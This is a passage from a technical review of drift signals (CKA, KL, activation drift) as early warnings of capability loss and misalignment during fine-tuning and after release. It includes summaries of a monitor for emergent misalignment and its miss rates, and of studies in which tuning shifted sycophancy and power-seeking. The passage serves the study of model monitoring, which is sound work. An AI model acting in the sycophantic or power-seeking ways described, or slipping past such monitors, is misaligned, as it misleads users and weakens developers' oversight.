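| Attention entropy, size of change | −0.84 | −0.73 |
| Attention entropy, signed change | 0.36 | 0.31 |

CKA also correlated with retention on two other image tests, at between 0.89 and 0.94. Its lead over embedding drift and weight change is less certain. The core runs cover only 16 distinct configurations, and when Xia resampled these, the differences between the three signals could have been due to chance.

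The study's original hypothesis was that attention entropy would track forgetting. It did so well within each combination of dataset and training method, with an average absolute correlation of 0.86, but the sign of the correlation varied. On satellite images, the best settings for full fine-tuning and LoRA raised entropy by almost the same amount (0.99% and 0.98%), but retention was 41% with full fine-tuning and 86% with LoRA.

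Xia suggests that the sign depends on where the useful evidence lies in an image. Land use shows in texture across the whole image, while a pet or a traffic sign is a single object. If so, attention should spread on DTD and concentrate on GTSRB. In the later layers, which determine the overall sign, this happened in 7 of 8 DTD configurations and all 8 GTSRB ones. Attention entropy therefore seems to reflect what the new task requires as well as how far training has gone, so it can't be used to compare runs on different tasks.

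A developer is more likely to need help choosing between runs that do about equally well on the new task. Among the satellite runs within two percentage points of the best validation accuracy, the signals selected runs with these levels of retention:

| Method of selection | Retention |
|---|---|
| Smallest change in attention entropy | 24.0% |
| Random choice, on average | 41.2% |
| Highest CKA | 50.1% |
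| Lowest embedding drift | 56.9% |

Choosing runs by CKA improved on a random choice by 9 points, which is useful but much less than a correlation of 0.96 might lead one to expect. The results also vary by task. On DTD, the size of the entropy change selected the same run as CKA, while weight change selected a run with 23.0% retention when one with 86.2% was available. Weight change does not account for where in the network the changes are. For example, tuning only the last block at a high learning rate moved the weights further than one full fine-tuning configuration did, but kept 83.8% of the old accuracy, compared with 22.3% for the full fine-tuning run.

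The settings with the best validation accuracy for each task and method show how much of the pattern comes from the training method:

| Task | Method | New-task accuracy | CKA | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Full | 97.2% | 0.802 | 41.2% |
| Satellite images | LoRA | 95.2% | 0.900 | 86.4% |
| Pets | Full | 88.3% | 0.676 | 21.8% |
| Pets | LoRA | 89.9% | 0.935 | 97.7% |
| Textures | Full | 71.8% | 0.743 | 21.4% |
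| Textures | LoRA | 71.2% | 0.945 | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs | Full | 94.6% | 0.711 | 7.0% |
| Traffic signs | LoRA | 80.8% | 0.876 | 67.2% |

A CKA alarm at 0.85 would flag every full fine-tuning configuration here and no LoRA configuration, so it would provide no information beyond which method was used. Among the full fine-tuning configurations, the one trained on pets had the lowest CKA but kept three times as much of the old accuracy as the one trained on traffic signs.

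The learning rate explains much of the remaining variation. For full fine-tuning on satellite images, retention fell from 55.0% at the lowest learning rate to 3.7% at the highest. In three of the four core combinations of task and method, retention fell with every increase in learning rate. Within such a group, the learning rate alone would have a rank correlation of −0.97 with retention if the results for the three seeds at each learning rate never overlapped with those at another. CKA's rank correlation with retention averaged 0.79 within groups, though LoRA on pets caused so little forgetting that there was hardly anything to rank. The study doesn't test whether CKA still helps once the learning rate and method are taken into account.

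Xia studied one model family and short runs, and CLIP may be an unusually favourable case for representation drift. It classifies an image by comparing the image's final embedding with fixed text embeddings, so embedding drift is close to being output drift. That can't be the whole explanation, because CKA on the first four layers alone still had a correlation of 0.92. (CKA after the first epoch did about as well as CKA at the end, which matters for early warning.)

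### Why activation distance did worse on digits

In the digit-and-clothing experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, activation distance explained 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, while forward KL explained 96%. An R² of 0.55 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74, well below the CLIP results. Different scoring may explain part of the gap. A rank correlation can be high for any steadily rising or falling relationship, whereas this R² measures how well a quadratic curve fits the data.

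The choice of metric is another possible reason. Shenfeld and colleagues used plain distances, which count rotations and changes of scale that later layers might undo. CKA, which ignores rotation, might have done better, but they did not report testing it as a predictor. In CLIP, embedding drift did nearly as well as CKA even though it also counts rotations, so a metric apparently doesn't have to ignore rotation to predict well.

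The mix of training methods has the most direct support as an explanation. Xia's runs all used supervised training, whereas the digit experiment pooled SFT with RL, and activation change followed a different curve for each method. The digit experiment's learning rates covered a range about ten times as wide as Xia's, so a narrow range can't be the cause.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared representations in language models, using a variant of CKA called CKNNA, which counts only pairs of prompts that are close neighbours in both models:

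$$\text{CKNNA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\alpha_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\alpha_{ij}K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{ij}\alpha_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

K and L are the tables of dot products between prompts in the two models, after centring. The factor α is 1 if prompts i and j are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both models, and 0 otherwise. If α were 1 for every pair, the formula would give ordinary CKA. CKNNA is therefore more sensitive than CKA to changes in which prompts are close together, and less sensitive to changes in the overall layout.

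On random Wikipedia paragraphs, CKNNA similarity to the base model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, for models with similar accuracy on the new task. The SFT models also forgot more, which fits the idea that representation drift accompanies forgetting. But we can't tell from a comparison of two training methods whether CKNNA would correctly rank several SFT runs by how much they forgot.

The probe sets also differ. The Wikipedia paragraphs were unrelated to the new tasks, while Xia used images from the new task. This difference can't explain why the correlations were higher for CLIP than for digits, because the digit ranking didn't use CKNNA. Experiments on language models show more clearly that the probe set matters.

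### Behaviour and representations in language models

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether representations and behaviour change together. They trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights on mathematics or programming, then measured behaviours such as refusing harmful requests and agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy). SFT changed the behavioural scores by 5.0 percentage points on average and RL by 1.5. About as many scores improved under SFT (28 of 60) as got worse (30).

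For seven behaviours, they also measured how clearly the model's activations separated examples of the behaviour from examples of its opposite. They averaged the activations of each group at one layer, took the distance between the two averages, and divided it by the same distance in the base model. A ratio below 1 means the two groups have moved closer together. SFT lowered the ratio for several behaviours, including refusal, while RL left most ratios near 1. Adding a KL penalty to SFT gave results between those of SFT and RL, for both behaviour and representations.

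Across checkpoints, this ratio correlated with the change in all seven behaviours. The correlations were 0.81 for both refusal and self-awareness, 0.69 for stereotyping, 0.65 for accepting correction and 0.57 for coordinating with other AI systems, but −0.78 for sycophancy and −0.95 for power-seeking. The correlations are strong, but the confidence intervals imply that each is based on only about 20 checkpoints. Some of the checkpoints come from the same run, and each run used a single seed.

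The mixed signs make monitoring harder because a developer would have to calibrate the sign for each behaviour, as with attention entropy in CLIP. Elcock and colleagues suggest that a negative correlation may arise because the measured direction represents the absence of the behaviour, or because the behavioural score falls as the behaviour increases. The first explanation doesn't work for this measure, since the distance between two averages is the same whichever one is subtracted from the other. The method also requires examples of every behaviour of interest, so it can't detect damage nobody has thought of.

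The overall distance from the base model's representations can be measured without such examples, but it didn't show when behaviours recovered. During SFT, it rose at every checkpoint, even when behaviours such as sycophancy partly returned to their original level.

The evidence on CKA in language models is mixed. Liu and colleagues repaired damaged models by training them to imitate their undamaged versions, and measured CKA between the two. After pruning, which deletes part of a network, performance could recover while CKA fell. The paper is inconsistent about models damaged by fine-tuning. According to the abstract, CKA rose along with performance in these models, but according to the description of the experiments, this happened only after quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. The paper is therefore not reliable evidence on whether CKA tracks forgetting.

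Wu provides a clearer test, though with only three final models. Wu taught a Qwen model with 125 billion weights in its main network word inflection in seven languages, one after another. Wu did this in three ways: storing the new knowledge only in a built-in lookup table, training a single LoRA adapter throughout, and training a new adapter for each language and merging it into the weights. The table compares the resulting models on 128 mathematics problems unrelated to the training, using activations taken just before the output layer.

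| | Relative distance | CKA | Change in retention loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 55.5% |
| Lookup table | 0.26 | 0.63 | −0.01 | 53.1% |
| One shared adapter | 0.97 | 0.37 | −0.10 | 25.0% |
| Merged adapters | 0.64 | 0.13 | −0.09 | 73.4% |

CKA was lowest for the model that improved most. Relative distance correctly flagged the shared adapter as damaged, which retention loss did not, but it was also high for the merged adapters. Much of the change in accuracy came from formatting. The scoring software could not read a final answer in 56 of the base model's outputs, 96 of the shared adapter's and 33 of the merged adapters'. Mathematical ability may therefore have changed less than the scores suggest.

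Wu also shows why a distance can't determine the damage on its own. The output layer gives each possible next token a score, and the model prefers the token with the highest one. If *h* is the list of activations entering that layer, and *u* and *v* are the output layer's weights for the right token and a competitor, then

$$\text{new lead}=\text{old lead}+(u-v)\cdot(h_{\text{tuned}}-h_{\text{base}})$$

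Suppose the right token's logit is 3 higher than the competitor's and *u* − *v* has length 1. A drift of length 10 at right angles to *u* − *v* leaves this gap unchanged, but a drift of length 4 in the direction that reduces the gap fastest puts the competitor ahead by 1.

Despite this, distance tracked forgetting well when Wu measured it on prompts in the previously learned languages. For each language except the last, Wu measured how far later training moved the model's activations on that language's prompts from where they were just after the model learned it. Across the 18 combinations of language and method, this drift had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the rise in retention loss. In a similar experiment on Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.71.

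Drift on general mathematics and code prompts did not track this forgetting. The lookup-table version had by far the lowest general drift, yet its retention loss on the earlier languages rose by 0.31, compared with 0.30 for the shared adapter and 0.16 for the merged adapters. General text rarely used the table entries that training had changed, but prompts in the earlier languages used some of the same entries as the later languages. Each experiment used one task order and one seed, but the result supports measuring drift on old-task prompts, as the theory does for output drift.

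## Does drift warn early enough during training?

There is little evidence that output drift gives useful advance warning of capability loss. In one family of image models, representation drift measured a sixth of the way through training correctly ranked runs by how much they would forget, but ranking runs is easier than deciding when to stop one. In the most careful experiment on lead time, the median lead time was zero, though that experiment monitored harmful behaviour rather than lost abilities. A drift alarm may still help decide when to run tests that need more compute.

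### What an early-warning test requires

An early-warning test compares two moments in each damaged run: when the monitor first sounds an alarm, and when direct tests first show damage.

$$\text{lead time} = T_{\text{damage}} - T_{\text{alarm}}$$

A positive lead time means the alarm came before the capability loss. The developer has to fix the threshold before looking at the test runs, because in hindsight one can usually find a level that drift crossed just before the loss. The test also needs runs with no capability loss, in which any alarm, at any point, counts as a false alarm.

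Validation loss and retention loss should be evaluated the same way as drift, each with its own threshold set to give the same false-alarm rate. Suppose that at a false-alarm rate of 10%, drift crosses its threshold at step 300, retention loss crosses its threshold at step 250, and direct tests show damage at step 400. Drift gives 100 steps of warning, but retention loss is the better monitor because it gives 150.

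How early drift warns of capability loss depends heavily on the direct test it is compared with. Suppose accuracy on an old task starts at 80% and falls by 1 point every 100 steps. With a 400-question test, the drop becomes statistically clear at about 5.5 points, around step 550. With 4,000 questions, it becomes clear at about 1.75 points, around step 175. A drift alarm at step 300 therefore comes 250 steps before the smaller test detects the drop, but 125 steps after the larger one does. If a developer measures drift at every step but runs the benchmark only every 100 steps, that schedule alone adds about 50 steps to drift's apparent lead.

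Scoring rules can also make a model look damaged when it isn't. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a model on financial filings and tested whether it could still extract details from them. Partway through training, its accuracy was 61.6% under strict matching, but 98.8% when the scorer accepted "1" as well as "Item 1".

Calling a run harmless also requires evidence, since a small test can easily miss a real drop. Yuan used an equivalence test, which requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy to lie within 5 points of zero. Accuracy on one task fell by only 3.5 points on average, but the task failed the test because one of its intervals extended to a drop of 5.3 points. Gains elsewhere shouldn't cancel such losses. *Replay on Demand* (2026) uses the rise in retention loss over the base model as a live signal during further pretraining. Its forgetting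 score prevents improvement in one capability from hiding decline in another.

A developer needs less warning if the damage can be undone. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of robot monitors, counts an alarm as early if it sounds before the fastest successful attempt would have finished, but such an alarm may still come too late to prevent the failure. In fine-tuning, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, so a late alarm wastes some computation but doesn't ruin the model.

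### Drift grows with training steps

A correlation between drift and damage within one run is weak evidence that drift can warn of damage, because both tend to grow with training, as they did in the evolution-strategy runs. Suppose drift rises identically in ten runs, but only five steadily lose an old ability. Drift and damage would correlate almost perfectly within each of those five runs, but any drift threshold would stop all ten runs at the same step, just as a fixed step limit would.

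Comparing different runs at the same step removes this problem. Another safeguard is to test the step number as a monitor too, and credit drift only with what it adds beyond the step number. The digit-and-clothing experiment's R² of 0.96 was calculated without either safeguard, and most of its data points are checkpoints from different stages of training.

Shenfeld and colleagues also looked at individual updates in that experiment, which partly avoids the problem because neither quantity accumulates. For each update, they calculated the gradient of the loss on the clothing images, the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase forgetting fastest. They then took the cosine of the angle φ between this gradient and the actual update. For a small update Δθ to the weights,

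$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx \nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\Delta\theta=\lVert\nabla L_{\text{old}}\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\cos\varphi$$

so a positive cosine means that the update makes clothing recognition worse. Updates that changed KL more also tended to point more towards forgetting, and the correlation was strong. Because the cosine ignores the length of the update, this is more than the obvious fact that bigger steps do more damage.

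The result supports a link between drift and forgetting, but it provides little evidence on whether drift gives early warning. Both measurements describe the same update, so neither forecasts the other. The calculation also requires old-task images and labels, and a developer who has those can measure retention loss directly.

### Ranking runs after one epoch

Xia tested whether early drift can rank runs by their eventual forgetting. In the 48 core CLIP runs, CKA after the first of six epochs had a rank correlation of 0.959 with final retention, almost the same as the 0.960 for CKA at the end of training. In the 48 held-out runs, the correlations were 0.938 after the first epoch and 0.952 at the end.

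The early readings worked because the order of the runs barely changed during training. The core runs' CKA rankings after the first and last epochs had a correlation of 0.998. An epoch was only about 50 steps, and the learning rate peaked within about the first 15. The median run made 40% of its total weight change in the first epoch. Xia points out that the first epoch may be less informative with a longer warm-up.

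CKA had no special advantage this early. In the held-out runs, embedding drift, weight change and the size of the change in attention entropy all had absolute correlations of 0.94 or 0.95 after one epoch. The runs differed mainly in learning rate and training method, so almost any measure of how fast a model was changing would probably have ranked them similarly.

A direct test after one epoch predicted final retention just as well as drift did. Accuracy on 1,000 labelled images from CIFAR-100, the general image test, had a correlation of 0.967 with final retention. Xia treats this as an upper limit because the test uses labels from the benchmark being predicted. The result also suggests that forgetting was already measurable by then, so the advantage of drift was that it needed no labels rather than that it detected forgetting earlier. The early forgetting measure in *TuneAhead* is the same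 kind of direct test.

Early ranking can still save a lot of computation. A developer could train eight runs for one epoch, then finish only the one with the highest CKA. But even that run may do unacceptable damage, and the ranking doesn't show when to stop it. Xia's study sets no alarm threshold, so it has no lead times or false-alarm rates.

### When drift levels off

Yuan's experiment shows that a drift reading can look reassuring when the prompts come from the wrong task. Yuan used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss also included an SFT term to keep the preferred answers likely. Yuan started with a version of Qwen3.5-4B that had already been through SFT and trained it for 180 steps with each of eight random seeds.

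The preference margin measures how strongly the model has learned the preferences. Here it is half the rise in average log-probability per token on preferred answers, minus half the rise on rejected ones. Yuan measured reverse KL per token on the correct answers to the extraction task, and also tested how well the model wrote tool calls and routed questions to one of five categories. The preference data included some tool calls, but no routing or extraction. The table shows averages over the eight seeds.

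| | Margin | KL on extraction | Extraction accuracy | Tool-call accuracy | Routing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 97.5% | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Step 20 | 0.75 | not measured | 98.8% | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| Steps 24–30 | 1.09 | 0.022 | 99.5% | 93.9% | 81.6% |
| Steps 84–98 | 3.12 | 0.057 | 98.8% | 89.1% | 58.7% |
| Steps 112–138 | 5.13 | 0.083 | 97.9% | 93.0% | 62.6% |
| Step 180 | 6.73 | 0.082 | 97.0% | 95.2% | 63.6% |

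KL levelled off at about 0.08 while the margin kept growing. Routing and tool-call accuracy also rose slightly over that period, which makes the plateau less worrying. At least 96% of the margin came from rejected answers becoming less likely, which can continue without changing the model's predictions on extraction much further.

Yuan measured KL only on extraction, the one task that passed the equivalence test, so the drift on routing prompts, where accuracy fell by 30 points, is unknown. The KL readings also started too late to test whether drift gives early warning. By step 20, before the first reading, routing accuracy had already fallen by at least 6 points in every seed.

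Damage didn't grow steadily. Around steps 84 to 98, the model gave an invalid category in 20% of routing answers, often inventing a label such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". By the end of training, this had fallen to 11%, while the share of answers with a valid but wrong category had risen. Testing only the final model would have missed the worst point.

Yuan also measured the loss on correct answers for all three tasks, which is a form of retention loss. By the end of training, it had risen by 0.15 per token on extraction, 1.04 on tool calls and 1.47 on routing. The rises rank the tasks in the same order as their falls in accuracy, but the sizes don't correspond. Tool calls had about 70% of routing's rise in loss but only about an eighth of its fall in accuracy, so one threshold would not suit both tasks. The comparison covers only the start and end of training, so it can't show whether retention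 loss would have given earlier warning than KL.

### Calibration error as a warning

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Unlike drift, it requires known correct answers and no comparison with the base model.

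In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia models in successive rounds on mixtures of original data and text generated by the previous round's model. They report that when calibration error rose more than 50% above its baseline, accuracy fell significantly in the next round 91% of the time, and that this signal preceded 87% of all such falls. The diversity of the model's outputs fell at the same time as accuracy, so it gave no early warning. Perplexity was inconsistent and sometimes improved while accuracy got worse.

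In the main example, 30% of the maths data was synthetic. After one round, calibration error had risen from 0.08 to 0.14, while accuracy had fallen only from 24.1% to 23.8%. Accuracy then fell to 21.3% in the second round.

The paper is inconsistent about this example, though. Its main results table gives an accuracy of 19.3% for the same model, task, data mixture and round. If that figure is right, accuracy had already fallen by almost 5 points when calibration error rose, so the rise gave no early warning.

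Precision also depends on how common damage is. If half the rounds in the study preceded a fall in accuracy, the reported figures imply a false-alarm rate of 8.6%. With the same false-alarm rate and recall, precision would be 53% if damage occurred in only 10% of rounds. Du and colleagues seem to have chosen the 50% threshold using the same experiments on which they report its performance, so it may do worse on new ones. They also measured accuracy on the tasks the models were trained on, so their results are at most indirect evidence about capability loss.

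### A monitor with measured lead times

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to a proper early-warning test. Emergent misalignment is when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. It differs from capability loss, but the monitoring problem is similar because the damage appears outside the training task.

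The monitor tracked seven directions in the model's activations, each for a trait such as honesty, harmlessness or power-seeking. Each direction was the difference between the base model's average activations under system prompts that encouraged the trait and under prompts that discouraged it. Every 10 training steps, the monitor ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far the model's average activation had moved along each direction. A regression model converted these seven measurements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm when the prediction passed 6%.

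The researchers used LoRA to train four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. They calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others. In direct tests, 217 of the 468 test checkpoints exceeded the 6% limit.

| Signal | Harmful checkpoints missed | False alarms on harmless checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Size of activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
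| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The monitor was accurate but rarely gave early warning. In the 24 runs that became harmful, the alarm came before the measured damage in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in 4. The median lead time was zero and the mean was 0.4 steps. Because readings were 10 steps apart, an alarm at the same checkpoint as the damage could have come up to 10 steps before or after it. The timing of the damage was also uncertain because each direct test used only 72 answers. At a true misalignment rate of 6%, such a test has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points.

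All five alarms counted as false were on runs that later became harmful, so they were early warnings. None of the 12 runs that stayed harmless set off the alarm. But those 12 all used the same dataset, and even if they were independent, the true false-alarm rate per run could be as high as 22%.

The size of drift alone was not enough to identify harm. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on either harmful or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Harmless answers produced 72% as much drift as harmful ones in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. The monitor still separated the two because the pattern of drift across the seven directions differed. It missed 6.2% of harmful checkpoints, all close to the limit, and gave false alarms on 0.9% of harmless ones.

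An alarm based only on the size of the drift became almost useless in longer training. When the researchers trained the models on harmless instruction data for 626 steps, an alarm based on movement along the main direction of drift flagged about 69% of the checkpoints, although none exceeded the 6% limit. They then added the step number and the drift per step to the monitor and included a long harmless run in the calibration data. The revised monitor caught every harmful checkpoint in comparable long runs and gave few false alarms in most cases. This is direct evidence that a drift threshold has to account for training time.

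RL can produce large harmless drift for another reason. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study RL that rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning text before it can change without limit and without lowering the reward. They also prove that for any cap on drift, some higher cap allows a higher expected reward. They measure drift from human language rather than from a base model, and the proof doesn't show how much drift useful training needs in practice. But it suggests that on hard reasoning tasks, an alarm on total drift may stop runs that are succeeding.

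### No direct comparison with validation loss

A search of papers published since mid-2025 found none that directly compared how early output drift and validation loss signal capability loss. An earlier or more obscure study may exist.

In the closest comparison, by Nghiem and colleagues, activation drift missed about half as many harmful checkpoints as training loss and raised fewer false alarms. But training loss is a weaker baseline than validation loss, and retention loss would have been stronger than either. The comparison also does not show whether drift warns earlier than training loss, because the researchers report lead times only for the full monitor.

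The missing test would not be hard to run. A group with saved checkpoints from several dozen fine-tuning runs could measure output drift, validation loss and retention loss on all of them, set a warning threshold for each measure on half the runs, and compare lead times on the other half. Most of the work would be testing old abilities at every checkpoint.

### Noise and how often to measure

Drift measured on training batches is noisy because each batch contains different prompts. If KL varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over a batch of 8 prompts has a standard error of 0.07, enough to hide a real rise from 0.05 to 0.10. A probe set of 1,000 prompts reduces the standard error to 0.006. If the probe set is fixed, differences between prompts also mostly cancel when the developer compares checkpoints.

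Smoothing reduces noise but delays the alarm. Averaging the last 20 batch readings cuts the standard error to 0.016, but if drift is rising steadily, the average lags 9.5 steps behind. This lag hardly matters over a run of 5,000 steps, but it matters a lot if the damage occurs in the first 20.

Readings should be closest together at the start of training. The early collapse in the speech-recognition runs by Wang and colleagues was at its worst by step 8. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, drift along their main direction reached its full size within 10 steps. One reasonable schedule is to measure at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and then every 50 steps. If each training step uses 32,000 tokens, one reading on 1,000 responses of 200 tokens takes about as much compute as two steps, so measuring every 50 steps adds about 4% to the run's compute.

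Taking more readings also raises the chance of a false alarm. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that a standard correction for repeated checks made detectors less sensitive to real changes.

Some RL software already stops updates when KL passes a limit, but it does so to avoid training on outdated outputs, not to detect capability loss. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm, makes several updates using each batch of the model's outputs. As the model changes, those outputs become less representative of what it would now produce. Many implementations therefore stop using a batch once the KL from the model that generated it passes a target such as 0.01, then collect a new batch.

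Stopping at a target KL limits how far the model moves on each batch, but not how far it ends up from the base model, because the reference changes with every batch. For a normal distribution whose mean shifts a little with each batch, the KL from the starting point is proportional to the square of the total shift. After 100 batches with a KL of 0.01 each, the total is 1 if every shift is at right angles to the others, but 100 if they all point the same way. Neither the target nor the total shows whether the model has lost an ability, so a developer shouldn't treat the stopping rule as a test for damage.

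### Setting a threshold from repeated runs

An alarm threshold should be set by running the whole monitoring procedure on harmless cases. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a study of monitors for safety classifiers, the permitted false-alarm rate was 30%. One monitor gave false alarms on 87 of 90 samples of data that hadn't drifted when its threshold came from a single estimate of its normal reading, but on only 8 of 90 when the threshold came from replaying such data through the monitor.

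To set a drift alarm for fine-tuning, a developer can repeat a harmless run with different random seeds and measure drift at the same steps each time. The developer calculates the mean and standard deviation of drift at each step, then expresses every reading as a number of standard deviations above that step's mean. A run's score is its highest reading on this scale. If the alarm is set at the highest score among *n* harmless runs, it has about a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of sounding on a new harmless run. Because each run has only one score, this rate already accounts for checking drift repeatedly during the run.

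With 5 calibration runs, the false-alarm rate is about 17%, and lowering it to 10% takes 9 runs. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* reports no false-alarm rate for its real robot because five calibration runs were too few to set a 10% threshold. Estimating how often the alarm misses harmful runs also requires testing it on harmful runs. Even if it catches all 10 harmful runs in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%.

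Yuan's eight seeds show why the alarm threshold should change during the run. Mean KL was 0.022 (standard deviation 0.005) at the first reading and 0.082 (standard deviation 0.008) at the end. If the readings are roughly normally distributed, a 5% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of 0.032 at the first reading and 0.098 at the end. A new run that reached 0.06 by the first reading would be far outside the usual range, but an alarm fixed at 0.098 would not go off.

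The same seeds also show the main danger of this method. All eight runs lost at least 16 points of routing accuracy, so a threshold based on them would not flag similarly serious damage. A developer who had tested only extraction would have considered the runs harmless. Calibration runs therefore need much broader tests than the runs the alarm will later monitor.

Repeating one dataset with new seeds also makes a monitor look more reliable than it will be on new data. Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor within the calibration data by holding out either one seed or one dataset at a time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of harmful and harmless checkpoints classified correctly, was 94.7% with seeds held out but 71.7% with datasets held out. Without the medical-advice data in calibration, the monitor missed most of the harmful medical-advice checkpoints for three of the four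 models. The problem could be worse for output drift, since its correlation with forgetting was often negative on one of the two training sets in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*.

Thresholds may not carry over to another model or training method either. The monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every harmful checkpoint of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, and it still missed 16.4% after recalibration on that model. Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 22% of harmful checkpoints from full fine-tuning of the same models. Even recalibration did not make the monitor reliable for runs that started from an already misaligned model. A team that fine-tunes the same model every week on similar data can collect suitable calibration runs, but a team doing a single run on new data may have none.

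## Monitoring after release

Running the same prompts through a released model at regular intervals takes little compute and can detect small changes in the model, but it doesn't show whether those changes did harm. Drift on live traffic is harder to interpret because users' prompts change as well. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate will probably raise at least one within a month, even if the model never changes. Most of the evidence on monitoring after release comes from related problems rather than from fine-tuning damage in language models.

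### What changes in production

During a training run, the developer chooses the prompts, has correct answers for at least some of them, and knows when the weights change. After release, users send new kinds of requests, most of which have no known correct answer. A company that uses a model through an API may not learn that the provider has updated it under the same name. A developer may also keep tuning a released model on new data, and each update can reduce its capabilities.

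*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) treats silent provider updates and changing inputs as separate causes of failure. In its review of 36 verifiable public incidents, 53% were silent failures, which people discovered only through audits, complaints or manual review. Incidents that reach the courts or the press are not a random sample, so the share among all failures could be quite different.

A monitor can take three kinds of drift reading, which respond to different causes:

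| Reading | What it compares | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | recent prompts with earlier prompts | users |
| Output drift on live traffic | recent answers with earlier answers | users, the model or the serving software |
| Output drift on a fixed probe set | answers to the same prompts, then and now | the model or the serving software |

Suppose a model refuses 2% of billing questions and 20% of medical ones, and medical questions rise from 10% to 40% of traffic. The overall refusal rate goes from 3.8% to 9.2%, though the model is the same. If an update cuts refusals of medical questions to 6.5% during the same shift in traffic, the overall rate stays at 3.8% despite the large change in the model's behavior. A fixed probe set would show no drift in the first case and clear drift in the second.

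A developer who still has the released version can also run it and the current version on the same sample of recent prompts. This isolates the change in the model and covers requests that the probe set lacks. An API provider may remove the old version, so the user has to save its answers in advance. If the developer tunes the model repeatedly, the best reference is the last version that passed a full set of tests, which may not be the previous version.

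### Drift detectors against an error monitor

The clearest comparison of drift with a more direct monitor comes from research on mobile networks. A radio signal gets distorted on its way to the receiver, which estimates the distortion from known symbols called pilots. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small neural network that makes this estimate.

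Their error monitor hid a quarter of the pilots from the network, had the network predict them, and compared the predictions with the received signal after correcting for noise. This estimates the network's error without requiring the true distortion. Two other monitors measured how far the inputs or the network's activations had moved from normal. The researchers set all three to a 5% false-alarm rate in one familiar radio environment, then tested them in others. They counted a period as harmful if the error was at least 1.5 times that in the familiar environment, and as harmless if it was at most 1.2 times.

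| Monitor | Alarms in harmful periods | Alarms in harmless periods |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated error | 82% | 9% |
| Activation drift | 58% | 34% |
| Input drift | 38% | 31% |

Activation drift raised alarms in 59% of periods in an environment absent from training, although the network's error there was within 9% of normal. It also missed the damage fast-moving users caused in the familiar environment. Averaging readings over five periods improved the error monitor to 96% and 8%, but raised the drift monitors' alarm rates in harmless periods to 60% and 53%. The averaging probably removed noise and left a real but harmless shift.

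Even monitoring the estimated error could lead to the wrong choice of method. On one test schedule, 33% to 39% of data blocks could not be decoded when estimated error determined whether to use the network or a conventional method, compared with 16% to 17% when only the conventional method was used. The network's errors were smaller overall, but they were of a kind that the receiver handled badly. Using a statistic that targeted those errors reduced the failure rate to between 19% and 20%.

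The comparison of monitors used a network whose weights stayed fixed, so its detection rates don't apply to fine-tuning damage in language models. It is still useful to distinguish unfamiliar conditions from harmful ones and to find correct answers in live data. For a language model, those answers might come from running tests on generated code or measuring how much staff edit a draft before sending it.

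Darabi and colleagues also let the network keep training on live data. After 200 steps, its error had grown by a factor of 1.2 to 5.4. A check on fresh held-out pilots rejected 91 of 147 attempted updates, which limited the harm. The same kind of check would suit developers who repeatedly tune a language model.

### Do changing prompts predict worse answers?

Input drift may still matter for language models. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on real chatbot conversations from particular periods, user groups or regions. They tested each tuned model on prompts from a different period, group or region. GPT-4o judged whether its answers were better or worse than those from the same base model tuned on data that included the new setting.

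On average, the models lost 73% of these comparisons to the better-matched model. This percentage does not measure how much performance fell. The table also shows how similar the prompts were, using the MAUVE score, which was 0.96 for random samples of the same data.

| Change in prompts | Similarity | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
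| Different region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Over time, longer gaps brought both more prompt drift and more losses. But prompts differed least between user groups, and losses were almost as common there as between regions. The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to the size of the problem when comparing different kinds of shift.

These results are a reason for developers to watch for new kinds of users, whom even an unchanged model may serve badly. But they don't show that input drift can detect damage from fine-tuning. If an update ruins the model's arithmetic but users keep sending the same requests, input drift stays at zero.

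### Steady outputs while accuracy collapses

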